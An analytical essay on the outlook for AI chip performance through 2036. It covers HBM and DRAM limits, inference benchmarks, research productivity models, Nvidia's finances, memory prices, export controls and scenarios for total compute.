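Over the nine years, memory and links improved more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit speed but more slowly than 8-bit speed. By the roofline rule, an H100 running an 8-bit model has to serve about 295 users at once to reach its peak speed, and a Rubin running a 4-bit model has to serve about 450. Memory has fallen behind, but not by much given that peak speed rose 18-fold between the two cases.

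Industry totals look even better for memory. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips grew 4.1x a year, and that total computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Both totals include growth in the number of chips, but dividing one rate by the other cancels it out. If the two estimates cover similar periods, bandwidth per unit of computing capacity rose by about a quarter each year.

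### How HBM works and how much faster it can get

HBM consists of ordinary DRAM dies in a stack. The manufacturer grinds the dies thin, runs copper connections vertically through them and places them on a base die that handles communication. As Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains, TSMC's CoWoS packaging then joins the stacks and the processor in one package. The bandwidth of a stack, in bytes per second, is

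number of data wires × bits per second on each wire / 8

Rubin has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of the B200, a Blackwell chip, because it has twice as many data wires and each carries about 1.4 times as many bits per second. Both chips have eight stacks of memory, but the B200's HBM3E has 1,024 wires per stack and Rubin's HBM4 has 2,048.

HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* explains that more wires are hard to add because the memory stacks sit beside the processor, and only a limited number of connections fit along its edges. Denser transistors let the same die do more arithmetic without lengthening its edges. Bandwidth can keep up only if engineers pack the connections more tightly, send signals faster or use more dies.

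HBM4E, the next version, relies mainly on faster signals. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, projected in 2025 that HBM5 would reach 4 terabytes a second per stack in about 2029, twice the speed of standard HBM4, and that HBM6 would reach 8 in about 2032. That growth of about 26% a year would be fast enough for the slowing path without any extra stacks, but the projection doesn't commit any manufacturer to achieving it.

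Energy may be a tighter limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading memory takes 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, Rubin would use 880 watts to read its memory at full speed, about half the 1,800 watts that Nvidia assumes for the whole GPU. Newer memory probably uses less energy per bit, but if that energy did not fall further, memory traffic alone would need about 4,700 watts by 2036 on the slowing path and 19,000 watts on the constant-rate path.

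### Why memory capacity grows slowly

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to a long wire when the chip reads it. The charge spreads along the wire and changes its voltage by

(V/2) · C_cell / (C_cell + C_wire)

where V is the supply voltage and the two C's are the capacitances of the cell and the wire. With illustrative values of 1.1 volts, 10 femtofarads for the cell and 40 for the wire, the change is 0.11 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces it to 0.06 volts, which is harder to tell from noise. A smaller capacitor also loses its charge sooner.

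Engineers therefore have to keep the capacitance nearly constant as they shrink the cell. They have done this by making capacitors very tall and narrow, but taller ones are hard to manufacture. Thinner insulation also raises capacitance, but it leaks more charge. These limits are a large part of why DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade.

HBM capacity per chip has grown mostly through more stacks and more layers per stack. The H100 has five active stacks, each with eight 2-gigabyte layers, and Rubin has eight stacks, each with twelve 3-gigabyte layers. Capacity rose 3.6-fold, with 1.6x from more stacks, 1.5x from more layers and 1.5x from higher-capacity memory dies. Taller stacks are harder to cool and to assemble without defects, and extra stacks take up more of the package.

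### Putting memory closer to the arithmetic

On-chip SRAM avoids the bottleneck at the edge of the die. Nvidia's LP30, which it obtained through a deal with the chip company Groq, has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a rack of 256 LP30s reads 40,000 terabytes a second. That gives each chip about seven times Rubin's bandwidth, but it has only 7% of Rubin's peak 8-bit speed. By the roofline rule, an LP30 needs to serve only about four users at once to reach its own peak.

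Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured 3,431 tokens a second from the rack on a model with 31 billion weights. The next-fastest public service reached 870, but it was also serving other customers, while the rack handled one request at a time. The disadvantage is that each chip holds little data. At 8 bits per weight, that fairly small model needs about 62 chips just to hold its weights, and SRAM density is improving by only about 5% a year.

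The startup d-Matrix stacks up to four layers of DRAM directly under the processor, so the connections between them can cover the whole die. It claims 20 times the bandwidth per area and 13.5 times less energy per gigabyte moved. HotHardware notes that there appears to have been no live demonstration yet. Each card holds 32 gigabytes, a ninth of Rubin's capacity. Stacking could greatly increase bandwidth if it works in mass production, but it does less for capacity.

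### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses it to compare chips by their memory and links as well as their FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens.

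On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200. It has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, 1.7 times the bandwidth and twice the memory. The rest of the gain probably comes partly from 4-bit arithmetic and partly from the system around the chip, since a GB300 rack links 72 GPUs and a standard H200 server links eight. Wing VC reports that the same B200 is 4.4 times as fast in a 72-GPU rack. The eightfold gain therefore doesn't come from improvement in the individual chip alone.

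The index is also theoretical and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

In Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied this index to all the AI chips sold by the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Li estimated that their total capacity to run agents grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6x. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 cancels the number of chips, so the growth factor for the average chip's capacity to run agents was about 1.8 times the growth factor for its peak speed. How much of the 4.6x came from better chips rather than more chips depends on how many chips companies added.

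| If the number of chips grew | Average capacity to run agents grew | Average 8-bit speed grew |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.1x | 1.7x |
| 2x | 2.3x | 1.3x |
| 2.6x | 1.8x | 1.0x |

The last row is an extreme case, because the newest chips are faster than the older ones. Better chips and systems therefore contributed at least 1.8x of the 4.6x, or 37% on a logarithmic scale. If the number of chips doubled, better chips and systems contributed 55%.

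But these are averages over every chip sold, so they can rise for years after the best chip stops improving. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the peak speed, so the average rose as Blackwell chips made up more of the total.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. In its model, Rubin has only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity, after an eightfold gain in the previous step. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit speed and 2.75 times its bandwidth, but the same 288 gigabytes of memory, which may explain why capacity grows less than speed or bandwidth.

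Nvidia's own figure is much higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack when running coding agents. Such a ratio can depend heavily on how fast each user's tokens have to arrive. For the earlier model with 100 billion weights and 2-gigabyte caches, the table shows how many conversations one GPU can serve at a required speed.

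| Tokens per second for each user | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 | 115 | 1.0x |
| 40 | 71 | 115 | 1.6x |
| 100 | 11 | 81 | 7x |
| 130 | 2 | 56 | 28x |

At 20 tokens a second, memory capacity limits both chips, so the newer one has no advantage. At 130, the GB300 spends nearly all the available time reading the weights and has little left for the caches. The same 2.75x increase in bandwidth can therefore look like no progress or a 28-fold gain, depending on the required speed. Benchmark results can also depend on the minimum speed the test sets. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on one test with such a minimum.

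### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. For each chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it estimated the costs of memory, logic dies, packaging and other parts, then multiplied them by the number of chips produced. Uncertainty about memory prices alone gives a range of 60% to 67% for late 2025. If every component's cost were at the end of its range that moved memory's share furthest in one direction, the share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%.

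Spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* attributes part of this increase to each chip containing more memory. The estimates cover only the chips and exclude costs such as networking, cooling and buildings, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

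With costs divided this way, doubling a chip's memory at the same price per gigabyte would raise its component cost by 63%, while doubling its logic silicon would add only 13%. Cheaper transistors would therefore reduce a chip's cost only slightly, and memory shortages can raise it considerably.

### Which measure is likely to slow first

Growth in memory capacity per package is likely to slow first. Capacity has grown more slowly than bandwidth, links or arithmetic since the H100, and it did not grow at all from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin. If DRAM density doubles by 2036 and stacks grow from 12 layers to 20, a package with eight stacks will hold about 3.3 times as much memory as Rubin. That gain, equivalent to 13% a year, is less than the 5.3x in the slowing path. Doubling the number of stacks would raise the gain to 6.7x but cost much more.

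The slowdown may not start with the next chip. Nvidia's 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra included a terabyte of HBM4E, 3.6 times Rubin's capacity, but a factor of two came from doubling the size of the package. If Nvidia sells the dies in pairs instead, each package would hold about half a terabyte, or 1.8 times Rubin's capacity.

Bandwidth has more room to grow, especially if stacking memory under the processor becomes practical. Peak FLOP/s could keep rising even when memory doesn't improve, because designers can add arithmetic units that spend most of their time waiting for data. A chip's listed peak FLOP/s could then keep improving at a significant but sub-exponential rate while the chip runs long agent conversations hardly any better than its predecessor.

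## Whether economic motivation is enough to keep progress going

The forecast applies only while someone has an economic reason to pay for better chips. That condition can mean several things. It may mean only that chips would stop improving if nobody would pay for better ones. Hardly anyone would dispute this, since no company would develop a new manufacturing process without customers, but it leaves open whether demand is enough to keep chips improving.

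Demand might also be sufficient for progress, meaning that chips will keep improving markedly as long as buyers want better ones. The forecast depends on this stronger claim. A third possibility is that demand sets the rate of progress, in which case chips could improve more slowly just because spending had stopped growing, even if buyers still wanted better chips just as much.

Demand leads to better chips mainly by paying for research, so much depends on how much progress a given amount of research buys.

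### How much research Moore's law has needed

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for the period from 1971 to 2014. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout, so the growth rate g was constant at 0.35. They measured research effort as the number of researchers the industry's research spending could have hired, dividing the total spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male graduates in the United States.

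By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to growth as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The increase in effort depends on which spending counts. It is 8-fold if each company's spending is scaled by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 347-fold for Intel alone.

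Critics have questioned how the study defines ideas and how it counts researchers. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the study defines an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also questions why anyone should expect exponential growth by default. The definition matters for the question in the study's title, but not for a forecast of percentage gains. Guzey and colleagues accept that it makes no difference to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

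The critics also show that four assumptions could together reverse the result. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the increase in effort from 18x to 8x. If only half of that research is still relevant to transistor density, the increase is 4x. If talented people have moved to software and the remaining researchers produce a quarter as many ideas each, effective effort has not grown at all. If ageing companies also make research twice as hard, effective effort has halved. The critics call this exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed stayed constant. The last two assumptions also would not help a chip company, which has to pay more for the same progress whether good ideas or good researchers have become scarce.

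The blog Nintil rechecked the data and found that Intel dominates the spending. Effort by TSMC and the equipment makers alone still rose about 8-fold from 1995 to 2015. Nintil considers this consistent with the study's 8-fold estimate, but that estimate covers 43 years, so Nintil's figure implies growth about twice as fast. Some of the difference may come from TSMC taking business from manufacturers outside the sample.

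Nintil's comparison of Intel and AMD suggests that a company's research spending does not reliably determine its rate of progress. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became six times as fast on a test of single-program speed, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. AMD's own budget does not fully explain this gain, because the company started from a weak position and benefited from TSMC's research.

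*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of US companies in general, finds that companies now obtain more patents per unit of research, but that their growth has declined after accounting for patents. If the same is true of chips, engineers still have plenty of ideas, but those ideas bring less growth than they used to.

### What happens if research stops growing

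Bloom and colleagues describe the falling productivity of research with the equation

g = α · S · A^(−β)

where S is research effort, A is the number of transistors on a chip, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress becomes harder. They estimate β for Moore's law by dividing the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% growth rate, which gives 0.2. Only one estimate in their study is lower, for cotton yields. The figure for the US economy is 3.4, and their two estimates for corn yields are 4.5 and 7.2.

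If research effort stays constant, the equation gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

and A grows by a factor of (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β). The next table applies this to chip speed, starting at 36% a year. This is a rough approximation, because β comes from transistor counts and not from speed.

| Research effort from 2026 | Speed in 2036, with 2026 set to 1 | Gain in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 6.3% a year | 22 | 36% |
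| Stays constant | 11 | 21% |
| Falls 10% a year | 5.0 | 9% |
| Halves at once, then stays constant | 3.8 | 13% |

Constant research effort would therefore produce the kind of growth the forecast describes. The yearly gain would shrink slowly without reaching zero. Growth would be sub-exponential even in the stricter sense, because growth that follows a fixed power of time eventually falls behind exponential growth at any constant rate. Research effort would have to shrink by about 9% every year to bring chips down to the slowing path's 5.3x.

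With constant research effort, the study's other estimates of research productivity give a total between about 7.5x and 13x. All of these estimates cover a period when transistors could still shrink a lot. Near a physical limit, β would rise, because each further gain would take much more work. With constant research effort, chips would follow the slowing path if β were about 0.67, more than three times the historical estimate.

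A low β also makes it easier for AI to speed up chip design. β has the same meaning in the earlier model of AI feedback, so if β is 0.2, growth would accelerate when each 1% improvement in chips raised effective research effort by more than 0.2%.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects a plateau in spending to have a much larger effect. In a comment on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, he argued that steady gains in hardware efficiency require exponentially growing research. He thought that if spending on chips levelled off, Nvidia's research budget would too, and the gains would "drop to near zero". He added that progress in AI software would probably slow for the same reason, making the overall slowdown worse.

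The equation supports Todd's claim that progress would slow, but by less than he suggests. If research stayed constant, chips would still improve by 21% a year after ten years and by about 8% a year after fifty. A drop to near zero would require a much higher β or large cuts in research.

Nesov replied that he used the historical trend as a starting point for discussion and was not confident it would continue. He wrote that people have always found it hard to predict what would keep Moore's law going, even while it continued. He agreed that a stall in price-performance would worsen the slowdown he described, but doubted that spending on computing would stop growing completely, because more people would keep adopting AI.

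Nesov also pointed out that semiconductor research takes many years to affect products, so the results of the spending boom have yet to appear. TSMC's estimate of five to seven years from development to high volume supports him. If research effort stopped growing in 2026 but this only affected chips six years later, they would still be 19 times as fast by 2036. Chip designs reach the market sooner than new processes, so the delay would be shorter for part of the gain. Even so, a plateau in research towards the end of this decade would mostly affect chips sold after 2036.

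In another reply, romeo expects transistor density to keep growing at a gradually falling rate. Todd answered that past growth in density depended on exponentially growing investment, and that AI chips will provide most of the additional money from now on. But he acknowledged that phones and other products might bring in enough money to keep transistor research growing.

### The cost of factories and new designs

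Factory costs, like research costs, rise as chips improve. According to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises 19% a year. If that held until 2036, a new factory would cost 5.7 times as much as one today. TSMC's logic density is growing by only about 11% a year, so for factories that process the same number of wafers, the building and equipment cost per transistor would rise by about 7% a year. Newer factories are often larger, so the actual increase is smaller.

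A chip company pays for a design once, however many chips it sells. A leading-edge design that cost $1 billion would add $200 to the cost of each chip if the company sold 5 million of them, but $20,000 if it sold 50,000. Rising design costs therefore drive out companies with small sales long before they stop the market leader.

Nvidia can easily afford a billion-dollar chip design at present. Its Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If design costs doubled every two years, though, they would reach $32 billion by 2036. Even Nvidia would then need much larger sales or longer gaps between generations.

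Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* takes a more pessimistic view because of growing costs. It argues that research effort cannot keep growing as it has, and that this explains much of the slowdown in computing power. But research effort only has to grow 7% a year, doubling each decade, which is slow compared with the recent growth of the AI chip market.

### How strong the motive is now

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 93% of it. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

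Buyers also appear to want more computing than they can get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3x to 4x a year while demand grows about 10x. At those rates, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year, which cannot last because prices would rise or companies would ration access. The analysis is informal, and Emberson and Sevilla say the two rates are hard to compare directly.

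The spending figures are more reliable. Epoch AI counted $156 billion of capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, in the first quarter of 2026. It projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027.

So far, this boom has not clearly made individual chips improve faster. Nvidia now earns about 7.6 times as much per quarter as it did on average in the year to January 2024. Yet performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, almost the same as over the previous decade, and the latest increase in 16-bit speed was the slowest of the four since 2017. Either demand only weakly affects the rate of progress, or its effect takes more than three years to appear.

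Nvidia's accounts also suggest that its research spending could keep growing for some time after sales stopped growing. NVIDIA (2025) reported operating expenses of $5.8 billion on revenue of $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Operating expenses include research, marketing and administration, so research spending was at most about 10% of revenue, down from about 15% in the year to January 2024.

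Suppose sales then stayed flat for ten years while wages rose 3.5% a year. To raise research effort by 6.3% a year, Nvidia would have to increase its research budget about 2.6-fold over the decade. Even if all its operating expenses grew that much, the increase would equal only about 25% of the $36 billion in operating income it earned that quarter. Nvidia could afford this, so Todd's argument depends on whether managers would choose to spend the money. They might cut research if they expected it to earn less in a flat market, or increase it to defend their market share.

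### Shortages, margins and prices

When buyers want more chips than factories can make, prices can rise even as the chips improve. The memory shortage of 2026 raised this risk because memory makes up about 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year agreements to buy memory.

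The effect on buyers depends on how the chip company passes the cost on. Suppose a new chip is 36% faster than the last, all its components except memory cost the same, and the company starts with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 75%.

| Rise in memory prices | Rise in component cost | Performance per dollar, same margin in per cent | Performance per dollar, same profit per chip |
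|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | +36% | +36% |
| 50% | 32% | +3% | +26% |
| 100% | 63% | −17% | +17% |

If memory prices double, the new chip is worse value than the old one if the seller keeps its percentage margin, but still clearly better value if the seller keeps only the same profit in dollars. The new chip is 36% faster in both cases, so a shortage could hold back price-performance for a year or two while individual chips kept improving as forecast.

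Nvidia may already be absorbing some of the extra cost. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. A rise of about 20% in memory prices would be enough to cause that drop if Nvidia's own prices and other costs stayed the same, but a different mix of products could also cause it.

High prices also give suppliers a reason to invest. Memory companies can build more factories, and multi-year agreements reduce the risk that demand will disappear before the factories open. Once supply catches up, competition can push margins down and give buyers more for their money.

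Shrinking margins can improve price-performance only once. If Nvidia had charged just enough to cover its costs in the quarter to October 2025, buyers would have received 2.7 times as much per dollar. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 10% a year to price-performance. The one-time gain of 4x that romeo expects from shrinking margins would leave almost nothing for research.

Buyers of whole data centres would gain less, as Nesov pointed out in reply to romeo. He cited figures that put Nvidia's GPUs at $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If GPU prices halved, the same money would buy only about 1.3 times as much computing. But he also noted that the rest of the data centre could keep getting cheaper even if chips did not.

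### What could weaken the motive

A fall in AI investment is the most obvious threat. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* reports that investors doubt whether capital spending on AI can stay this high. Nvidia is more exposed than TSMC, which also makes chips for phones and computers. About $272 billion of Nvidia's supply commitments fall due by January 2028. If its customers cut their orders before then, Nvidia would have to pay for components it could not sell, and might reduce research to do so.

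Such a fall would probably slow progress before stopping it. If research effort halved immediately and then stayed flat, the table above gives a total gain of 3.8x by 2036, with a 13% gain in the final year. That is well above the 5% that could count as clearly positive. Processes already close to production would also lessen the slowdown.

Export controls have reduced Nvidia's market, but the company still has an incentive to improve its chips. Its forecast of $130 billion assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Controls can also distort that incentive. Because US rules limit the performance of exported chips, Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H20. Epoch AI assumes a price of $12,000 for the H20 and $25,000 for the H100, but the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's computing capacity. At those prices, Chinese buyers paid about three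 times as much for each unit of computing. The gap is smaller for running language models, because the H20 has fast memory.

The same export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C costs $20,000 and has 77% of an H100's capacity. That is about $26,000 for the capacity of one H100, which is much better value than the H20. The controls may therefore hold back the best chip on sale in China while increasing the number of companies trying to improve chips.

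Limits on AI development could weaken or strengthen the incentive to improve chips. A cap on the computing used to train models would reduce demand for chips, although companies would still need them to run existing models. A cap on the electricity a data centre may use would make efficient chips more valuable, because data centres would need better chips to do more work with the same power. A cap on the speed of each chip would threaten the forecast most directly, because companies would not be allowed to make faster chips even if buyers wanted them.

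### When demand does not restart a stalled measure

Demand can stay strong for decades without reviving a particular kind of progress. Processor clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s, although buyers would have paid for faster processors. Today, Nvidia is signing multi-year contracts for memory, yet DRAM density still grows very slowly, so customers get more memory in each package mostly by paying for more silicon.

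Bloom and colleagues suggest aeroplane speed as another possible case, in which β is so high that research brings little progress. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s, even though air travel has grown enormously. Manufacturers have instead made flying cheaper, which passengers valued more than a faster flight at a much higher price.

The equation shows when demand would fail in the same way for chips. If research effort grows at a constant rate n, growth eventually settles at

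g = n / β

With research effort growing by 6.3% a year, a β of 0.2 sustains growth of 36% a year, a β of 1.3 about 5%, and a β of 3 about 2%. Demand is therefore enough for significant progress only if physical limits do not raise β too far. β is more likely to stay low enough for speed per package, which designers can improve in several ways, than for a single component such as the DRAM cell.

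## What each path means for the compute available to AI systems

Even if demand keeps chips improving, a faster chip is only one way for AI developers to get more computation. For a single training run, the amount is

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For example, 100,000 H100s running for three and a half months at 40% utilisation perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is close to the 3 × 10²⁶ that *Slowdown After 2028* estimates for the leading models of 2024.

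Because the factors multiply, a developer can make up for slower chips by increasing any of the others. But training time and utilisation can't grow for long. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach nine months around 2027, and there are economic reasons to think longer runs are not worthwhile. Lengthening training from three and a half months to nine and raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would together give a one-time gain of 3.9x.

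Slower progress in chips would make slightly longer training runs worthwhile. Suppose a developer must finish a run by a fixed date, while chips, software and budgets improve at a combined rate of g per year. Starting later gives the developer better resources but less time, and the best length for the run is 1/g years. A nine-month limit implies a g of 1.33. If the contribution from chips fell from 0.31 to 0.08, as it does by 2036 on the slowing path, the best length would rise to about eleven months.

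### How recent growth divides

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) analysed 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit speed of these systems grew 2.5x a year (90% confidence interval: 2.4x to 2.7x). The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6x a year.

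The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and the result depends on the systems compared. The fastest system in January 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, so the performance of the fastest system grew only about 1.9x a year.

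Sales data suggest a similar split. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Performance per dollar has grown about 1.49x a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7x a year. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounted for 44% of the growth and higher spending for the rest. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

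The compute used to train leading language models has grown faster, by about 5x a year since 2020 (range 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that training costs have risen 3.5x a year, which implies that compute per dollar has grown only about 1.4x a year. Most of the growth in the largest training runs has therefore come from spending more on each run.

### The four paths with 14 times as many chips

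The scenarios below assume that the number of chips in use grows 1.3x a year, or about 14x in ten years. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, romeo suggested this rate as a long-run estimate for chip production after investment slows. For the three years from 2025, romeo expected 1.65x a year, because AI chips used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. At that pace, AI chips would take up all of that capacity in about five or six years, unless TSMC expanded it. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years.

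| Path | Speed of the best chip in 2036 | Total compute, all chips new | Total compute, average chip two years old | Yearly growth in chips needed to reach 300x with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate | 22x | 300x | 300x | 1.30x |
| Slowing | 5.3x | 73x | 110x | 1.50x |
| Linear | 4.6x | 63x | 99x | 1.52x |
| Plateau | 3.4x | 47x | 87x | 1.56x |

The world's computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. All four totals imply much slower growth. Even the constant-rate path gives only about 1.8x a year, because the number of chips grows much more slowly than it has recently.

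The middle columns differ because owners keep using older chips. With 1.3x growth a year, the average chip would be about two years old if owners retired each one after five years. The chips in use in 2036 would then perform like the best chip of 2034, and those in use in 2026 like the best chip of 2024. When progress slows, older chips fall less far behind new ones, so the constant-rate path leads the slowing path by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4.1.

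The calculation treats chip speed and chip numbers as independent, but both draw on the same supply of silicon. If each package contained four times as much silicon by 2036, making 14 times as many packages would require about 55 times as much silicon in total. Packages that got faster mainly by getting larger would therefore add less to the world's total compute than the table suggests.

### Making up for slower chips with more chips

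If chips follow the slowing path, the number of chips would have to grow 1.5x per year instead of 1.3x to provide as much compute as the constant-rate path. The number of chips in the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied has grown faster than that. But after ten years of 1.5x growth, the world would have about 57 times as many chips as in 2026, instead of 14 times as many.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. If spending per chip stayed the same and purchases grew in line with the number in use, 14 times as many chips would cost about $14 trillion a year by 2036, roughly a tenth of world output if output grows 3% a year. Closing the gap would cost $57 trillion a year, or nearly 40% of output. The industry could afford that many chips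 only if they became much cheaper or AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

An AI company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If both companies grew 4x a year from a combined share of 20%, and the world's compute kept tripling, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Until then, their compute could grow quickly even if chips improved slowly.

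Which path chips follow also matters little before 2030. Pilz and colleagues' trends imply that the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit FLOP/s, or 10,000 trillion per chip. Starting from Rubin's 4,000 trillion in 2026, chips would reach about 10,300 trillion by 2030 on the slowing path and about 9,800 trillion on the linear path. The system would also cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, so money and electricity are more likely than chip speed to stop companies from building it.

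### The power-limited case

Using more chips also requires more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. At a given efficiency, the same amount of compute takes the same power whether it comes from a few fast chips or many slow ones. If efficiency improves by 13% a year, the rate at 16 bits from the H100 to Rubin, the slowing path's 73x growth in compute would require about 640 gigawatts and the constant-rate path's 300x growth about 2,600. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole systems improved faster, by 34% a year, between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the two paths would require about 120 and 480 gigawatts.

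If the electricity supply is fixed, as it might be for a company that can't get a larger grid connection, compute can grow only as fast as energy efficiency. The next table applies the four rules to efficiency instead of speed, starting from each of the two rates above.

| Path for energy efficiency | Compute in 2036, starting at 13% a year | Compute in 2036, starting at 34% a year |
|---|---|---|
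| Constant-rate | 3.4x | 19x |
| Slowing | 1.9x | 4.9x |
| Linear | 2.3x | 4.4x |
| Plateau | 1.6x | 3.2x |

Every figure is far below the 47x to 300x that developers could reach by adding chips and power. Buying more chips can't close the gap between the paths. Running more chips at lower speeds would save some energy, but the owner would pay for hardware that never ran at full speed.

So far, companies have kept finding more power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over a similar period. These rates imply that compute per watt rose about 1.4x a year, although different sites can hold the two records. Companies could also spread a training run across several sites, as Pilz and colleagues suggest,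 so a limit on one site's power would not necessarily limit the run.

### When spending levels off

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training systems can't keep growing at their current pace for long after 2028. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35x a year, which would take it from $22–28 billion in 2026 to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost just about plausible but thinks spending on the 2030 scale probably won't happen unless AI becomes far more capable.

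Better price-performance accounts for only about a quarter of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Once spending stopped rising, all further growth would have to come from price-performance. Nesov estimates that training systems would grow about 2,000x from 2022 to 2028, but that at 1.4x a year the next 2,000x would take until about 2050.

That date depends on price-performance growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues fitted an equation to Moore's law in which the growth rate falls if research effort stays constant. If the rate fell that way, the second 2,000x would arrive around 2081. If the rate halved every five years, the second 2,000x would never arrive, because the total gain could not exceed about 11x. How the growth rate changes matters far more over such long periods than it does by 2036.

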